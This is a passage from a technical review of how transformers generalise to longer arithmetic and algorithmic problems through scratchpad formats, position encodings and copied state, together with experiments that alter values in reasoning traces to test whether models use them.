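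Labels did not make success on longer sums reliable. Ten models with FIRE were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All ten were perfect on sums of the lengths in training, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and two were close to zero at 100 digits. Changing the order of the training data also caused large differences. A model ten times the size did no better, and one with 5 million parameters reached 80 per cent at 100 digits. Labels make it possible for a model to learn a general method, but it can fit the training data perfectly without doing so.

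The length of the training sums mattered more than the size of the model. The best model did not generalise at all when trained on up to 10 digits. It reached 25 digits when trained on up to 20, 45 when trained on up to 30, and 100 when trained on up to 40.

Most current models, however, use rotary position encoding, which Zhou and colleagues at Apple found generalised less well than learned position vectors. In the DeepMind experiments, accuracy with rotary encoding fell noticeably beyond 60 digits, even with hints.

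### The same address without the label

If the labels only tell the model which digits belong together, it should be possible to provide that information without writing them. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, did this by changing the position numbers that the transformer receives along with its tokens. Normally these numbers count up from the start of the text. In position coupling, digits in the same column get the same number. For 653 + 49 = 702, with zeros added to equalise the lengths and the answer reversed, the input looks like this:

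| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

To write the 7, the model must add the two digits numbered 6 in the question, 6 and 0, and any carry. To find the carry, it needs the three tokens numbered 7, which are the 5 and 4 in the question and the 0 it has just written. Since 5 + 4 is 9 and the written digit is 0, there is a carry. Cho and colleagues found these two attention patterns in the two heads of a trained one-layer model.

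Models trained with position coupling on sums of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95 per cent on sums of up to 200 digits, the longest tested. Those trained on up to 10 digits had a median above 95 per cent on sums of up to 70 digits. These are medians over eight runs, so position coupling was more reliable than the DeepMind recipe and also worked on longer sums.

Cho and colleagues also tested index hints. Models trained with hints on up to 30 digits generalised to no more than 50 digits and failed completely from 70 onwards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to index hints, because the original code was not available and the team's reimplementation did not use FIRE. But even the best DeepMind model reached only 2.5 times its training length, compared with more than six times for position coupling.

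Written labels have several disadvantages that explain part of this gap. They double the length of the text, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training. The model has to predict every label in the answer, and one wrong label can make it use the wrong column. It also has to learn that each label belongs to the digit after it, and matching through an induction head takes two layers. One-layer models with hints could not even learn their training sums. With position coupling, this information is already part of the digit's vector, and one layer is enough. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer model with two heads can in principle add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. Vectors of 37 entries would allow 1,022 digits.

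The drawback is that someone has to know the structure of the task beforehand and number the tokens accordingly. That is easy for columns of digits, but a proof or a word problem has no obvious numbering.

### Needing only a few earlier tokens

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a general explanation of why these methods work. They prove, for a simplified model of attention, that training on short sequences is enough to handle longer ones under two main conditions. Each new token must depend on only a few earlier tokens, however long the text is, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another.

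Reversed addition meets the first condition because each digit depends on five tokens, as in the example above, however long the numbers are. It fails the second because matching digits move further apart as the numbers get longer. Position coupling fixes this by giving matching digits the same position number.

The team tested the first condition with a version of parity in which markers show which bits to include. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens, with at most 8 marked bits, were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 500 tokens. Accuracy fell rapidly when the test sequences contained more marked bits than any in training, even if they were short, so the number of relevant tokens mattered far more in this task than the length of the text.

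In a second experiment, the model wrote down its running parity after every bit, or after every second, third or fourth bit. All four versions were nearly perfect on strings of the lengths used in training. On longer strings, the model did better the more often it wrote the parity, although this made the scratchpad up to four times as long. Similarly, the model that predicted Python states several lines ahead lost accuracy on CruxEval. Writing the state more often adds tokens to the trace, but each step then depends on fewer tokens.

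However, models can generalize to longer strings without sparsity. They learned to find the most frequent symbol in strings much longer than those they had trained on, even though the answer depends on every symbol. RASP-L covers this case, unlike the sparsity account.

Golowich and colleagues also addressed the need to number the tokens by hand. In their *predictive position coupling*, the model predicts each new token along with its position number. They tried it on chains of variable assignments, where the model follows a starting variable through two to five steps and the input determines which assignment comes next. The model generalised to about three times the training length, but did much less well without the predicted numbers or without the scratchpad. As with index hints, the model produces an address at each step, but in a separate output instead of in the text.

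### Addresses and stored values

Copied labels let the model find the digits it needs by matching labels instead of counting. The only state a copied label holds is the column that the answer has reached. It does not serve any of the three purposes that a restatement might. It does not shorten the lookup, since adding labels puts the matching digits about twice as many tokens away. It does not mark the current version of a value, because neither of the two digits with a given label is out of date. It also does not carry the running result, which in addition can be recovered from the digits already written.

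Marking each bit's position does not replace storing the running parity in the scratchpad. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, tested a parity scratchpad that contained the running parity after each bit but no labels. Without the scratchpad, models could only guess on strings slightly longer than those in training. With it, the better models handled up to 35 bits. When the team also gave each bit and its running parity the same position number, the models were nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

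The same paper shows that stored values can be almost useless if the model has no way to locate them. For a sum such as 57 + 48 + 96, the scratchpad contains the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, so each step adds only two numbers. Cho and colleagues trained models on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. Models with coupled positions for both the digit columns and the order of the numbers had a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Models with the same running totals but ordinary position encodings failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

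A gain from a more repetitive trace may therefore come from its repeated names and labels instead of its repeated values. An experiment that deletes whole entries, such as "x = 7", removes both. Separating their effects would require deleting only the value or providing the address in some other way. Rahmani did roughly the latter by giving the Code World Model the correct next line at each step. Line numbers might have the same effect, because the model could find its next instruction by matching a number.

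## Copying the whole working state forward at each step

Index hints and line numbers help a model find a value where it was first written. The model can instead rewrite everything the computation still needs at each step, so that the next step starts from the line just above. It then never has to search far back, but it has to copy a lot of text without a mistake.

### A sum as a series of edited copies

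Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, based this approach on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any algorithm. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that rests on one cell. At each step, the machine uses the symbol under the head and its own current mode to look up in a fixed table which symbol to write there, which direction to move the head by one cell, and which mode to enter next. Only one cell changes, so each version of the tape is almost a copy of the last. A *Turing Program* is a scratchpad that works the same way, with each line a slightly edited copy of the line before.

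For the sum 4324 + 139, the model writes these lines:

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the question |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13: write 3, carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6: write 6, carry 0 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4: write 4, carry 0 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 and nothing: write 4, carry 0 |
| 4463 | the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9, so "e" is 4 and "j" is 9. They mark the two digits the model is adding, much as the head marks a cell. The brackets hold the carry and the part of the answer found so far, and "^" means a number has run out of digits.

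To get from the second line to the third, the model copies "43" unchanged. The next digit, 2, comes just before a letter, so the model rewrites it as "c" to mark it as the new last digit and drops the old "e". It does the same with the second number, adds 2, 3 and the carry, and puts the resulting 6 in front of the 3. Each edit depends on a few neighbouring tokens, and the rest is copying. For two 100-digit numbers, the model writes about 15,000 digits in all.

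Hou and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter transformer from scratch on sums of numbers with up to 50 digits. They used an arrangement called Hard-ALiBi for the 16 attention heads in each layer. Six heads could attend only to the most recent tokens, with windows ranging from one to six tokens, and the other ten could attend to the whole context but received no information about position. The context held 500 tokens, and once it was full, the oldest text dropped out.

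With 100-digit numbers, a line takes about 200 tokens at first, so the context holds little more than the current line and the one before it. The question soon drops out of the context, and the model can then get the remaining digits only from its own copies. By the time it adds the leading digits, it has copied them almost 100 times. A Turing Program is therefore close to a state-only method, and the model does rely on its restatements for the state.

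The model got 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. If copying errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the model miscopied about one digit in 750,000. The format also worked when the two numbers differed in length. Accuracy on longer sums varied a good deal among five models that differed only in their random starting weights, though less than it had among the Google DeepMind models with index hints.

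Hou and colleagues did not get comparable results without the scratchpad or with other position encodings. Their comparison does not include a scratchpad that avoids recopying, so it shows that copying everything forward can work, but not whether it is necessary. Addition does not require it, since the best DeepMind model generalized from 40 digits to 100 with labels and no recopying.

The stronger argument for Turing Programs is that they apply to tasks with no obvious labels. Models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits multiplied 100-digit numbers by a one-digit number with 97.1 per cent accuracy and by a three-digit number with 96.8 per cent. Hou and colleagues knew of no earlier work showing length generalisation on multiplication. Another model learned to perform linear regression by gradient descent, adjusting two weights after each example. It trained on problems with up to 50 examples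 and was over 95 per cent accurate on problems with 80, counting small rounding differences as correct.

Hou and colleagues also tested the claim that the method suits any algorithm by generating ten Turing machines with random tables and training a model on each. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. But each prediction covered only one step and started from a correct tape. The researchers acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a longer run, and that such long traces may have little practical use.

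### Copying by matching the last few tokens

All of this depends on accurate copying, which Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had studied on its own in *Repeat After Me* (2024). An induction head that matches only the current token can copy the wrong next token if the current one occurs twice. In "k e t a m e t o", the letter "t" is followed once by "a" and once by "o". The pair "e t" also occurs twice, so the head needs to match the last three letters, since "a" follows "k e t" and "o" follows "m e t".

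In Hard-ALiBi, the heads with short windows can gather the last few tokens into one vector. The unrestricted heads can then search the whole text for the same run of tokens (an n-gram), no matter how far back it is. A Hard-ALiBi model trained on strings of at most 50 tokens copied strings of 1,000 almost perfectly. Models with rotary encoding did far worse on long strings.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that for any n, a two-layer transformer exists that copies strings with an error rate below the chance that the string contains the same n-gram twice. Its vectors need only grow in proportion to n log D, where D is the number of possible symbols. For a random string of length L, the chance of a repeated n-gram is less than L²/Dⁿ. With 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is about 8 per cent for n = 5 and 0.3 per cent for n = 6.

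To test whether trained models copy this way, they planted duplicates in random strings, so that the same run of tokens appeared twice, usually followed by different tokens. Duplicates of up to four tokens had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell when duplicates were five tokens or longer, in the same pattern as a program that looks up the last five tokens.

Zhou and colleagues at Apple had found a starker case of the same weakness. They trained models to copy strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 50. The models copied perfectly when all the symbols in a string were different, but failed to generalise when the strings contained only two symbols, as in "a b a a b". Matching five symbols could not have solved this, because a string of 50 contains 46 runs of five and two symbols can form only 32 different runs, so some must repeat.

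Hou and colleagues' proof for Turing Programs has the same limit. If a Turing machine never produces a repeated n-gram and its head stays within the cells occupied by the input, then a program in RASP, the language on which RASP-L is based, can simulate the machine on every input that has no repeated n-grams. The program's length is proportional to n, and it stays correct for a number of steps exponential in n.

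Every line of a Turing Program repeats most of the line before, which seems to violate this condition. The program in the proof handles these repeats by counting the separators between lines and looking for matches only in the line just above. Repeats within a line remain a problem, and many ordinary computations produce them. For instance, a machine that clears part of its tape leaves a row of identical blanks. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) point out that a ban on repeats is incompatible with simulating every Turing machine.

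This is awkward for reasoning traces that restate their results, because they are full of repeats. The repeats are often harmless. In the addition example, an unprocessed digit is the same in every line, so the model can copy it from any line. It needs the latest line only where something has changed. The risk of a copying error is greatest when long stretches of text are alike but continue differently, as in the 128 nearly identical program lines where the Code World Model lost its place. Rahmani did not test whether that model copies by matching n-grams, but its errors are the kind one would expect if it does.

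### Hiding everything except the last state

Hou and colleagues let old text drop out of a fixed-size window. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) removed old text exactly at the boundary between one state and the next, but kept the question in context.

They started from a task that is surprisingly hard for transformers. The input is a list of links such as "a>x; n>y; q>a; t>n; y>t; x>q", followed by a query such as "a?t", meaning "is there a path from a to t?" The links form either two separate rings of equal size or one large ring. In this example, a, x and q form one ring and n, y and t form the other, so the answer is no.

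If each of the two rings has n links, any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, because they are too few to close a ring. A model has to combine at least n links to do better than guessing. Abbe and colleagues call this number the task's *globality*, or more precisely, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give some information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn a task from scratch only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows, a limit they call the globality barrier. They proved the conjecture for a variant of the ring task, under some technical assumptions. In practice, a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

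A scratchpad with useful intermediate steps helps the model overcome the barrier. If the model follows the links one at a time and writes "a>x>q>a", each new letter depends on only a few tokens, and transformers learn the task easily. More text alone does not remove the barrier, because the proof also covers a model that can write any amount of text but gets no training on what to write.

But they learn it only for paths of the length they were trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on rings where it had to follow 6 links and tested it on rings where it had to follow 12, with 24 links in the input both times. The model was perfect at 6 links and failed at 12.

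Their remedy, the *inductive scratchpad*, puts a marker between states. While the model writes a new state, a mask blocks all earlier states except the last one. The position numbers also restart, so that the last state seems to come directly after the question. Every step then looks like the first, and the model has to learn only one rule for turning the question and the current state into the next state. During training, the mask lets the model learn all the steps of a trace in one pass. When the model runs, one can delete the old states instead. With this change, a model trained on 6 links could follow 12.

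The mask hid the old states, and the new numbering kept the model from writing at positions it had never used in training. Either change could account for the improvement, so the experiment does not show that the old states caused the model's errors.

The inductive scratchpad also improved length generalisation on arithmetic. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits reached 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed (the number that fixes a model's starting weights and training order). On addition, one version generalised from 10 digits to 18. Another generalised from 4 digits to 26 by shifting the two numbers along at each step, but it needed random extra tokens in the question. The addition results also varied between seeds, and Abbe and colleagues report the median run.

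In the ring task, the state is just the current letter, because the links never change and the model can read them in the question. But a program that sorts a list or updates a table changes its memory as it runs, so a model that keeps only the question and the last state has to copy the whole memory forward.

### The cost of recopying, and a way to avoid it

Copying a state of S symbols at each of T steps takes S × T tokens. For 1,000 symbols and 10,000 steps, that is 10 million tokens, while a trace that records only changes needs about 10,000 entries. To read a value from the shorter trace, the model has to find the most recent entry for it, which is called latest-write lookup.

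Theorists who prove that transformers can imitate Turing machines normally use the shorter format, in which each token records the machine's new mode, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. *PENCIL* (2025) describes this as a standard construction, which works because one can reconstruct the tape from the history. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the trace grows only in proportion to the number of steps plus the length of the input. To read a cell, the transformer looks for the most recent token that wrote to it. But the model can never drop the old text, because at the last step it may have to read a cell written at the first. Recopying the whole state at each step uses more tokens but lets the model drop the earlier text.

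A Turing machine is also slow, because its head has to move one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any address in memory. Simulating t steps of an ordinary computer on a Turing machine can take about t² steps, and the trace grows accordingly. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that a transformer can avoid this slowdown by working with addresses directly.

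One of their constructions uses *continuous chain of thought*, in which each step produces an ordinary token and a vector that later steps can attend to. Suppose the next instruction adds a number to the contents of memory cell 7. The transformer first attends to the latest checkpoint, which holds the program's current line number and a few working values called registers. It then searches for the most recent entry with address 7 and retrieves the value stored there, or uses 0 if there is no such entry. Next it writes the two numbers in binary and adds them bit by bit in the trace. Finally it appends an entry with address 7 and the new value, followed by a new checkpoint.

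This takes on the order of t × log t steps, or t × (log t)² if the program also multiplies and divides. The construction never recopies the whole memory. At every step it rewrites the line number and the registers, which are small and frequently used. It looks up the rest of the state as needed, copying out the numbers an instruction needs just before using them.

The proof assumes a network of fixed size whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length and the number of steps. The number of bits in each stored value grows with the same logarithm. The proof also assumes "hard" attention, which gives all its weight to the highest score, however small the lead, and splits it equally in a tie. Li and colleagues do not know whether a fixed-size transformer that writes only ordinary tokens could do the same. Their construction for ordinary tokens needs a wider network for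 longer problems, and training on shorter problems leaves the added parameters untrained.

### Why a possible lookup may not be learned

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and the details of the construction give some reason to doubt that it would. The construction represents an address v by the vector (v, 1, −v, −1), scaled to length 1. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if the addresses are equal and less than 1 otherwise. For addresses 999 and 1,000, the dot product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. Hard attention can still select the matching entry, but softmax would give the two entries practically equal weight unless the network multiplied its scores by trillions.

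A trained model could represent addresses more robustly, but models asked to find the latest value have often failed. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, even when the total input length stayed the same. Telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped.

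In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the test on 39 models. Average accuracy fell from 94 per cent with three values per category to 3 per cent with 300. Just over half of the errors were older values from the right category, and in most of the others the model gave no value. The same models were better at finding the first value of each category, with 25 per cent accuracy at 300 values, so the length of the text cannot fully explain the errors.

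On a score that combines all difficulty levels, with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170 and OpenAI's o1 only 22. At least some transformers can therefore do the lookup well, and newer models may do better. Training on the task probably matters too. The changes-only model of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, which was trained on program traces, tracked six variables through 479 lines.

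To explain the difficulty, Kraus and colleagues used an idealised model of training. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, length generalisation can be guaranteed only for problems within the class TC⁰, which also limits transformers that answer without any trace. Copying strings that contain repeats is an obstacle for traces that recopy the state, and finding the last occurrence of something is an obstacle for traces that record only changes.

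Their solution to the first obstacle is to give every memory cell its own label, much like an index hint. The vocabulary then has to grow with the size of the problem. To get round the second, they write the old value next to each new one. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the trace records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Two changes lead to 1 and only one leads away from it, so the cell now holds 1. The model can count the changes in any order and never has to find the latest. (The two counts differ by only one, however, so the comparison becomes more delicate as the list grows.)

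Small models trained on problems of up to length 30 could solve parity at length 60 when they recorded changes this way, but not with an ordinary trace. On a task that tracks the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, models succeeded at up to 1.7 times the training length with labels alone, and did better still with labels and old values combined. These results come from the three best runs for each format, so they show what is possible with each format more than how reliably it works.

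Kraus and colleagues also gave three pretrained models a list of variable assignments and asked for the final values without any reasoning. All three did much better when a comment on each line gave the old and new values, as in "node_b: 1 -> 0". Restating the old value here seems to help the models work out which value is current. But the comment also repeats the new value, and that extra copy may account for part of the gain.

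### Copying only what the next step needs

A trace can also restate only the values that the next operation uses, instead of recopying everything or nothing. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a format called TAIL. It breaks an algorithm into minimal steps, and each step begins by writing out its inputs, wherever in the trace they first appeared. The model can then find the values before calculating, instead of doing both at once.

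Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on traces for eight types of algorithm and compared it with versions trained without one component of the trace format. This comes close to testing restating directly, because each version was trained on the format it had to use. On the longest problems, which were longer than those in training, copying the inputs into each step raised average accuracy from 71 to 82 per cent.

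The gain varied widely between types of algorithm. On the greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step, accuracy doubled from 31 to 62 per cent. On enumeration, which tries every possibility, it rose from 64 to 93 per cent, and on iteration from 68 to 84. Four other types gained between one and seven points. Dynamic programming, which builds up a table of partial results, lost three points on the longest problems but gained nine on those of medium length, so the loss may be due to chance.

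The number of extra tokens depends on how many inputs a step has, not on the size of the whole state. The format saves tokens, but the model still has to find each input once in the older text before copying it, so the history must be kept.

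## Changing a written value to see whether the model uses it

The TAIL experiment showed that copied inputs can raise accuracy, but not that the model read the copies. Researchers can test whether it does by changing one number in a trace and checking whether the later steps use the new number.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, changed values written in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model they fine-tuned on two tasks. One was long multiplication with numbers of up to five digits. The other was finding the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers, from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down.

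In the grid task, the trace is a second grid that holds the best sum for reaching each cell. If the first two rows of the question begin 15, 5 and 41, 61, the rows of the trace begin 15, 20 and 56, 117. The 117 is 61 plus the larger of the sum above it (20) and the sum to its left (56).

The model needed these traces. When it answered directly, it began to make mistakes at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on longer numbers, but with a trace it was right almost every time. It also failed on larger grids when it answered directly.

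### What the traces could do without

For 3773 × 6821, the model multiplies 3773 by 1, 20, 800 and 6,000, one digit at a time, and then adds the four partial products. Zhu and colleagues deleted every token that was not a number or symbol from the multiplication traces, including the words "digit" and "carry". A model trained on what remained did about as well as one trained on the full traces, and sometimes better. The numbers always come in the same order, so the model can probably identify the carry by its position.

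But the shortened traces still contain every copy of every number. The last partial product, 22638000, appears seven times: once as the result of its multiplication, once in the list of numbers to add, and five times as the model works through the sum. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without the words but does not test whether it needs the copies.

Zhu and colleagues also packed written values into *latent tokens*, vectors that have ten slots for each digit of a number, with a 1 in the slot that matches the digit and 0 in the others. In multiplication, one latent token held the digit and the carry from each step, and accuracy hardly changed. In the grid task, one latent token held a whole sum, and accuracy on 4×5 grids fell by about 9 percentage points.

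The model failed when it had to do too much computation between one token and the next. When each latent token held two neighbouring sums, the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding at once, instead of one. It still got most one- and two-digit sums right, but its accuracy on larger sums fell almost to zero. The Python models that skipped several lines at a time had a similar problem.

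### One changed carry

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues took the model's traces for 4×4 problems. They replaced one number in each with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. They counted a success if the final answer matched what the method would give with the changed number.

In one trace, they changed the first carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4:

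| Calculation | Original trace | With the changed carry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | write 1, carry 2 | write 1, carry **4** |
| 9 × 7 = 63, plus the carry | 65: write 5, carry 6 | 67: write 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 = 28, plus the carry | 34: write 4, carry 3 | 34: write 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56, plus the carry | 59 | 59 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471. Both factors were still in the context, so it could have recomputed 3 × 7 and restored the 2, but it used the carry written in the trace.

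The test succeeded on 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems, and more often on grids. The failures on multiplication fall into several groups:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut and ignored the changed value | 1,291 |
| It added the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| A partial product did not match the digits above it | 496 |
| It copied a partial product wrongly into the addition | 6 |
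| Other | 56 |

Most shortcuts came when the model multiplied by 0 or 1. For example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model then gave the same partial product as before. It had apparently copied 7967 from the multiplication instead of collecting the digits it had just written. So a model can write a value, use it in the next step, and then switch to an earlier source that is easier to use.

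The six copying errors are also informative, because the final addition restates partial products already in the trace. A model trained on this format copies them almost perfectly, so changing a partial product nearly always changes the sum.

Models without this special training also follow wrong values, though less consistently. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. An early version and the final version both answered ten addition problems correctly without a trace, but the traces the early version had written for these problems led to wrong answers. When Dalton gave both versions those traces, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven.

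*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports a similar test with Qwen3 models of four sizes, which answered questions about paragraphs in the prompt. Replacing the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph made 40 to 64 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. The models gave the inserted title in 28 to 42 per cent of cases, even though the prompt still contained the evidence. These two tests concern whole traces and final answers, so the models may have repeated a conclusion without calculating anything from it.

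### How a model reads the last state it wrote

Experiments on the internals of small transformers show how a model can use a written value in its next step. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (*Iteration Head*, 2024) trained models with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks such as parity. For parity, the trace contains the running parity after each bit.

Suppose the model has just written the fourth parity, and the next step requires the fifth bit of the question. The head in the first layer attends to the marker at the end of the question. The model can then identify the current step as the fifth by comparing the marker's position with its own. The head in the second layer attends to the fifth bit, and that layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) combines this bit with the fourth parity to produce the fifth.

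Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an *iteration head*. It looks up the next input but does not need to look up the latest state, because that state is the token the model is processing. It does not use older states. Accuracy stayed perfect when the team removed every attention route except these two, but fell almost to chance when they removed either one.

The lookup is also separate from the calculation, since a model trained to copy bits learned parity perfectly when the team retrained only the second layer's MLP. But a one-layer model also learned to write correct parity traces, so other mechanisms are possible. Parity is also unusually convenient because the whole state fits into one token.

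Zhang, Du and colleagues found a similar division in larger models trained on tasks with 60 possible states (*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, 2025). They used activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output from a different problem and measures the effect on the answer. Patching the MLPs had most of the effect, and patching single attention heads had little. In one analysis, the last MLP accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the score of the correct next state. They matched 90 per cent of that MLP's neurons to particular states. Each of these neurons responded to the combinations of old state and new input that lead to its state.

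Attention is still necessary even though the heads have a small effect, because the next input is at another position in the text and some head has to fetch it. Several heads may share this work, in which case patching one would change little.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) reports comparable evidence from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B. Merin gave the model short problems in which it writes one result and uses it in the next, as in "b = 5, a = 6". Merin left the text alone but changed the part of the internal vector at the written 5 that encodes its value. The next result changed to match in 81 per cent of cases.

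When the model answered without writing b, Merin replaced all the internal vectors between the equation for b and the token before the answer. If the model had been carrying b forward internally, the answer should have changed to fit the new b, but it did so in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. Replacing the vectors at one of the numbers in the question changed the answer in 88 to 90 per cent of cases. In these problems, the model seems to carry b from one step to the next only if it writes b down.

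### Keeping count without writing the count

A model can carry state forward without writing it in the text as a number. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long passage. Letting the models reason first raised their average accuracy over passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

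The detailed analysis covers Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model. When the models answered directly, the relevant attention heads attended broadly to all the records at once. When the models reasoned, they listed the records one by one, and the heads attended mainly to each record just before the model copied it into the trace.

Reasoning also made the count easier to read from the model's internal vectors. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier used the vectors at the end of each listed record to predict how many records the model had listed so far, and it was 98 per cent accurate. Without reasoning, the equivalent test on the records in the passage gave 46 per cent.

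To check that the models used this count, Shan and colleagues took lists without numbers and replaced the vectors at one record with those from the next. For example, a model that had listed three records received the vectors from the fourth. If it relied on them, it should skip the fourth record and list the fifth. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with zero and two trials when each model received its own vectors back. Nearly all of these lists then continued correctly from the new place.

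The vectors also contained information about the record itself, so the models may have used the identity of the last record (Paris) as much as its position (fourth) to continue. In either case, the model can store its progress in a copied record even if the trace contains no count. Deleting the copy would also delete that progress, which a reader could not tell from the text alone.

### When only the newest state is intact

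An iteration head does not use older states, which suggests that a model may need only the newest one. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with *continuous thoughts*, internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself instead of writing words. They trained two-layer transformers to decide which of two points in a network of links is reachable from a starting point. They did not train the models on what each thought should contain.

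The team replaced up to eight of the earliest thoughts with random noise and recomputed the later ones. Accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent if they restored the original last thought before the model answered, but collapsed if they kept the version recomputed from the corrupted thoughts.

The model could also produce the later thoughts and the right answer from an intact thought in the middle of the chain, even when everything before it was corrupted. Corrupting that thought too broke the rest of the chain. The earlier thoughts therefore mattered only because the model needed them to produce the later ones.

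This is strong evidence that the newest state can be sufficient while the question remains in the context. The result is harder to extend to written traces because each thought is a vector of 768 numbers, which may hold many possible paths at once, while a written token holds much less information. The model also produces its answer from the position of the last thought, which gives that thought a built-in advantage. Some versions trained with a method that uses less compute lost accuracy when the earlier thoughts were corrupted, even with the last one restored.

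### A value written twice

None of these experiments isolates the effect of restating a value. In the carry example, the changed carry was the only written copy, and each continuous thought was a new state rather than a copy of an earlier one. To isolate the effect, an experiment would need to change only the first or only the second copy of a value that appears twice in the trace.

Suppose a trace contains "3773 × 20 = 75460" and later repeats the result in a line such as "the first two products are 3773 and 75460". The model must then write their sum. An experimenter could change 75460 to 75860 in either place, or in both, and let the model continue:

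| Copy changed | Sum if the model uses the second copy | Sum if it uses the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79233 | 79233 |
| First only | 79233 | 79633 |
| Second only | 79633 | 79233 |
| Both | 79633 | 79633 |

Changing both copies of the written result shows whether the model uses it. If the model recalculates 3773 × 20 instead, its final answer will be 79233 every time. Changing only one copy shows which copy the model uses. The model might also notice that the copies differ and recalculate. It would have no such contradiction to notice when both copies have the same wrong value, so comparing its answers in the two situations would show whether this happens.

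Moving or deleting copies of a value would help show what the restatement does. If it shortens the distance the model has to look back, the model should favour the second copy less when both are equally far back. If it marks the current version, the model should favour the later copy even when the two are side by side. If a second copy only adds attention weight, the model should not clearly favour either. If the model reads the state from the restatement, it should perform equally well with the first copy deleted.

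The first copy of a value remains in the model's internal state after the model writes a second. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined conversations where a value changes and found that both the old and the new value could still be read from the internal vectors at their own positions, with roughly 87 to 94 per cent accuracy. At the point of decision, however, it was hardly possible to read which value was current.

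Changing the first copy also affects the vectors at later tokens, because those tokens attend to it. Merin found that changing one digit in a question leaves a detectable difference in the vectors at the end of the prompt, although standard methods of reading those vectors mostly miss it. The second copy's vectors could therefore contain traces of the first. A stricter test would also swap the vectors at the second copy while leaving the text unchanged.

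### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have run the full test, but several have run parts of it. Some of the edits in the multiplication experiment changed a partial product in the list of numbers to add, leaving the original result intact a few lines earlier. Others changed the final product where the trace repeats it. The model probably used the newer copy of the partial product, since often going back to the original would likely have caused more than six copying errors. But Zhu and colleagues do not give separate results for these edits, and the model could have used the original in some of the 767 cases counted as addition errors.

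*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) compared how often GPT-4 recovered from different kinds of error planted in its traces. It recovered most often from a miscopied number and least often from a wrong result that had carried over into later text. This would be expected if a correct copy elsewhere helps the model recover, but the errors also differed in kind, so the number of wrong copies may not be the reason.

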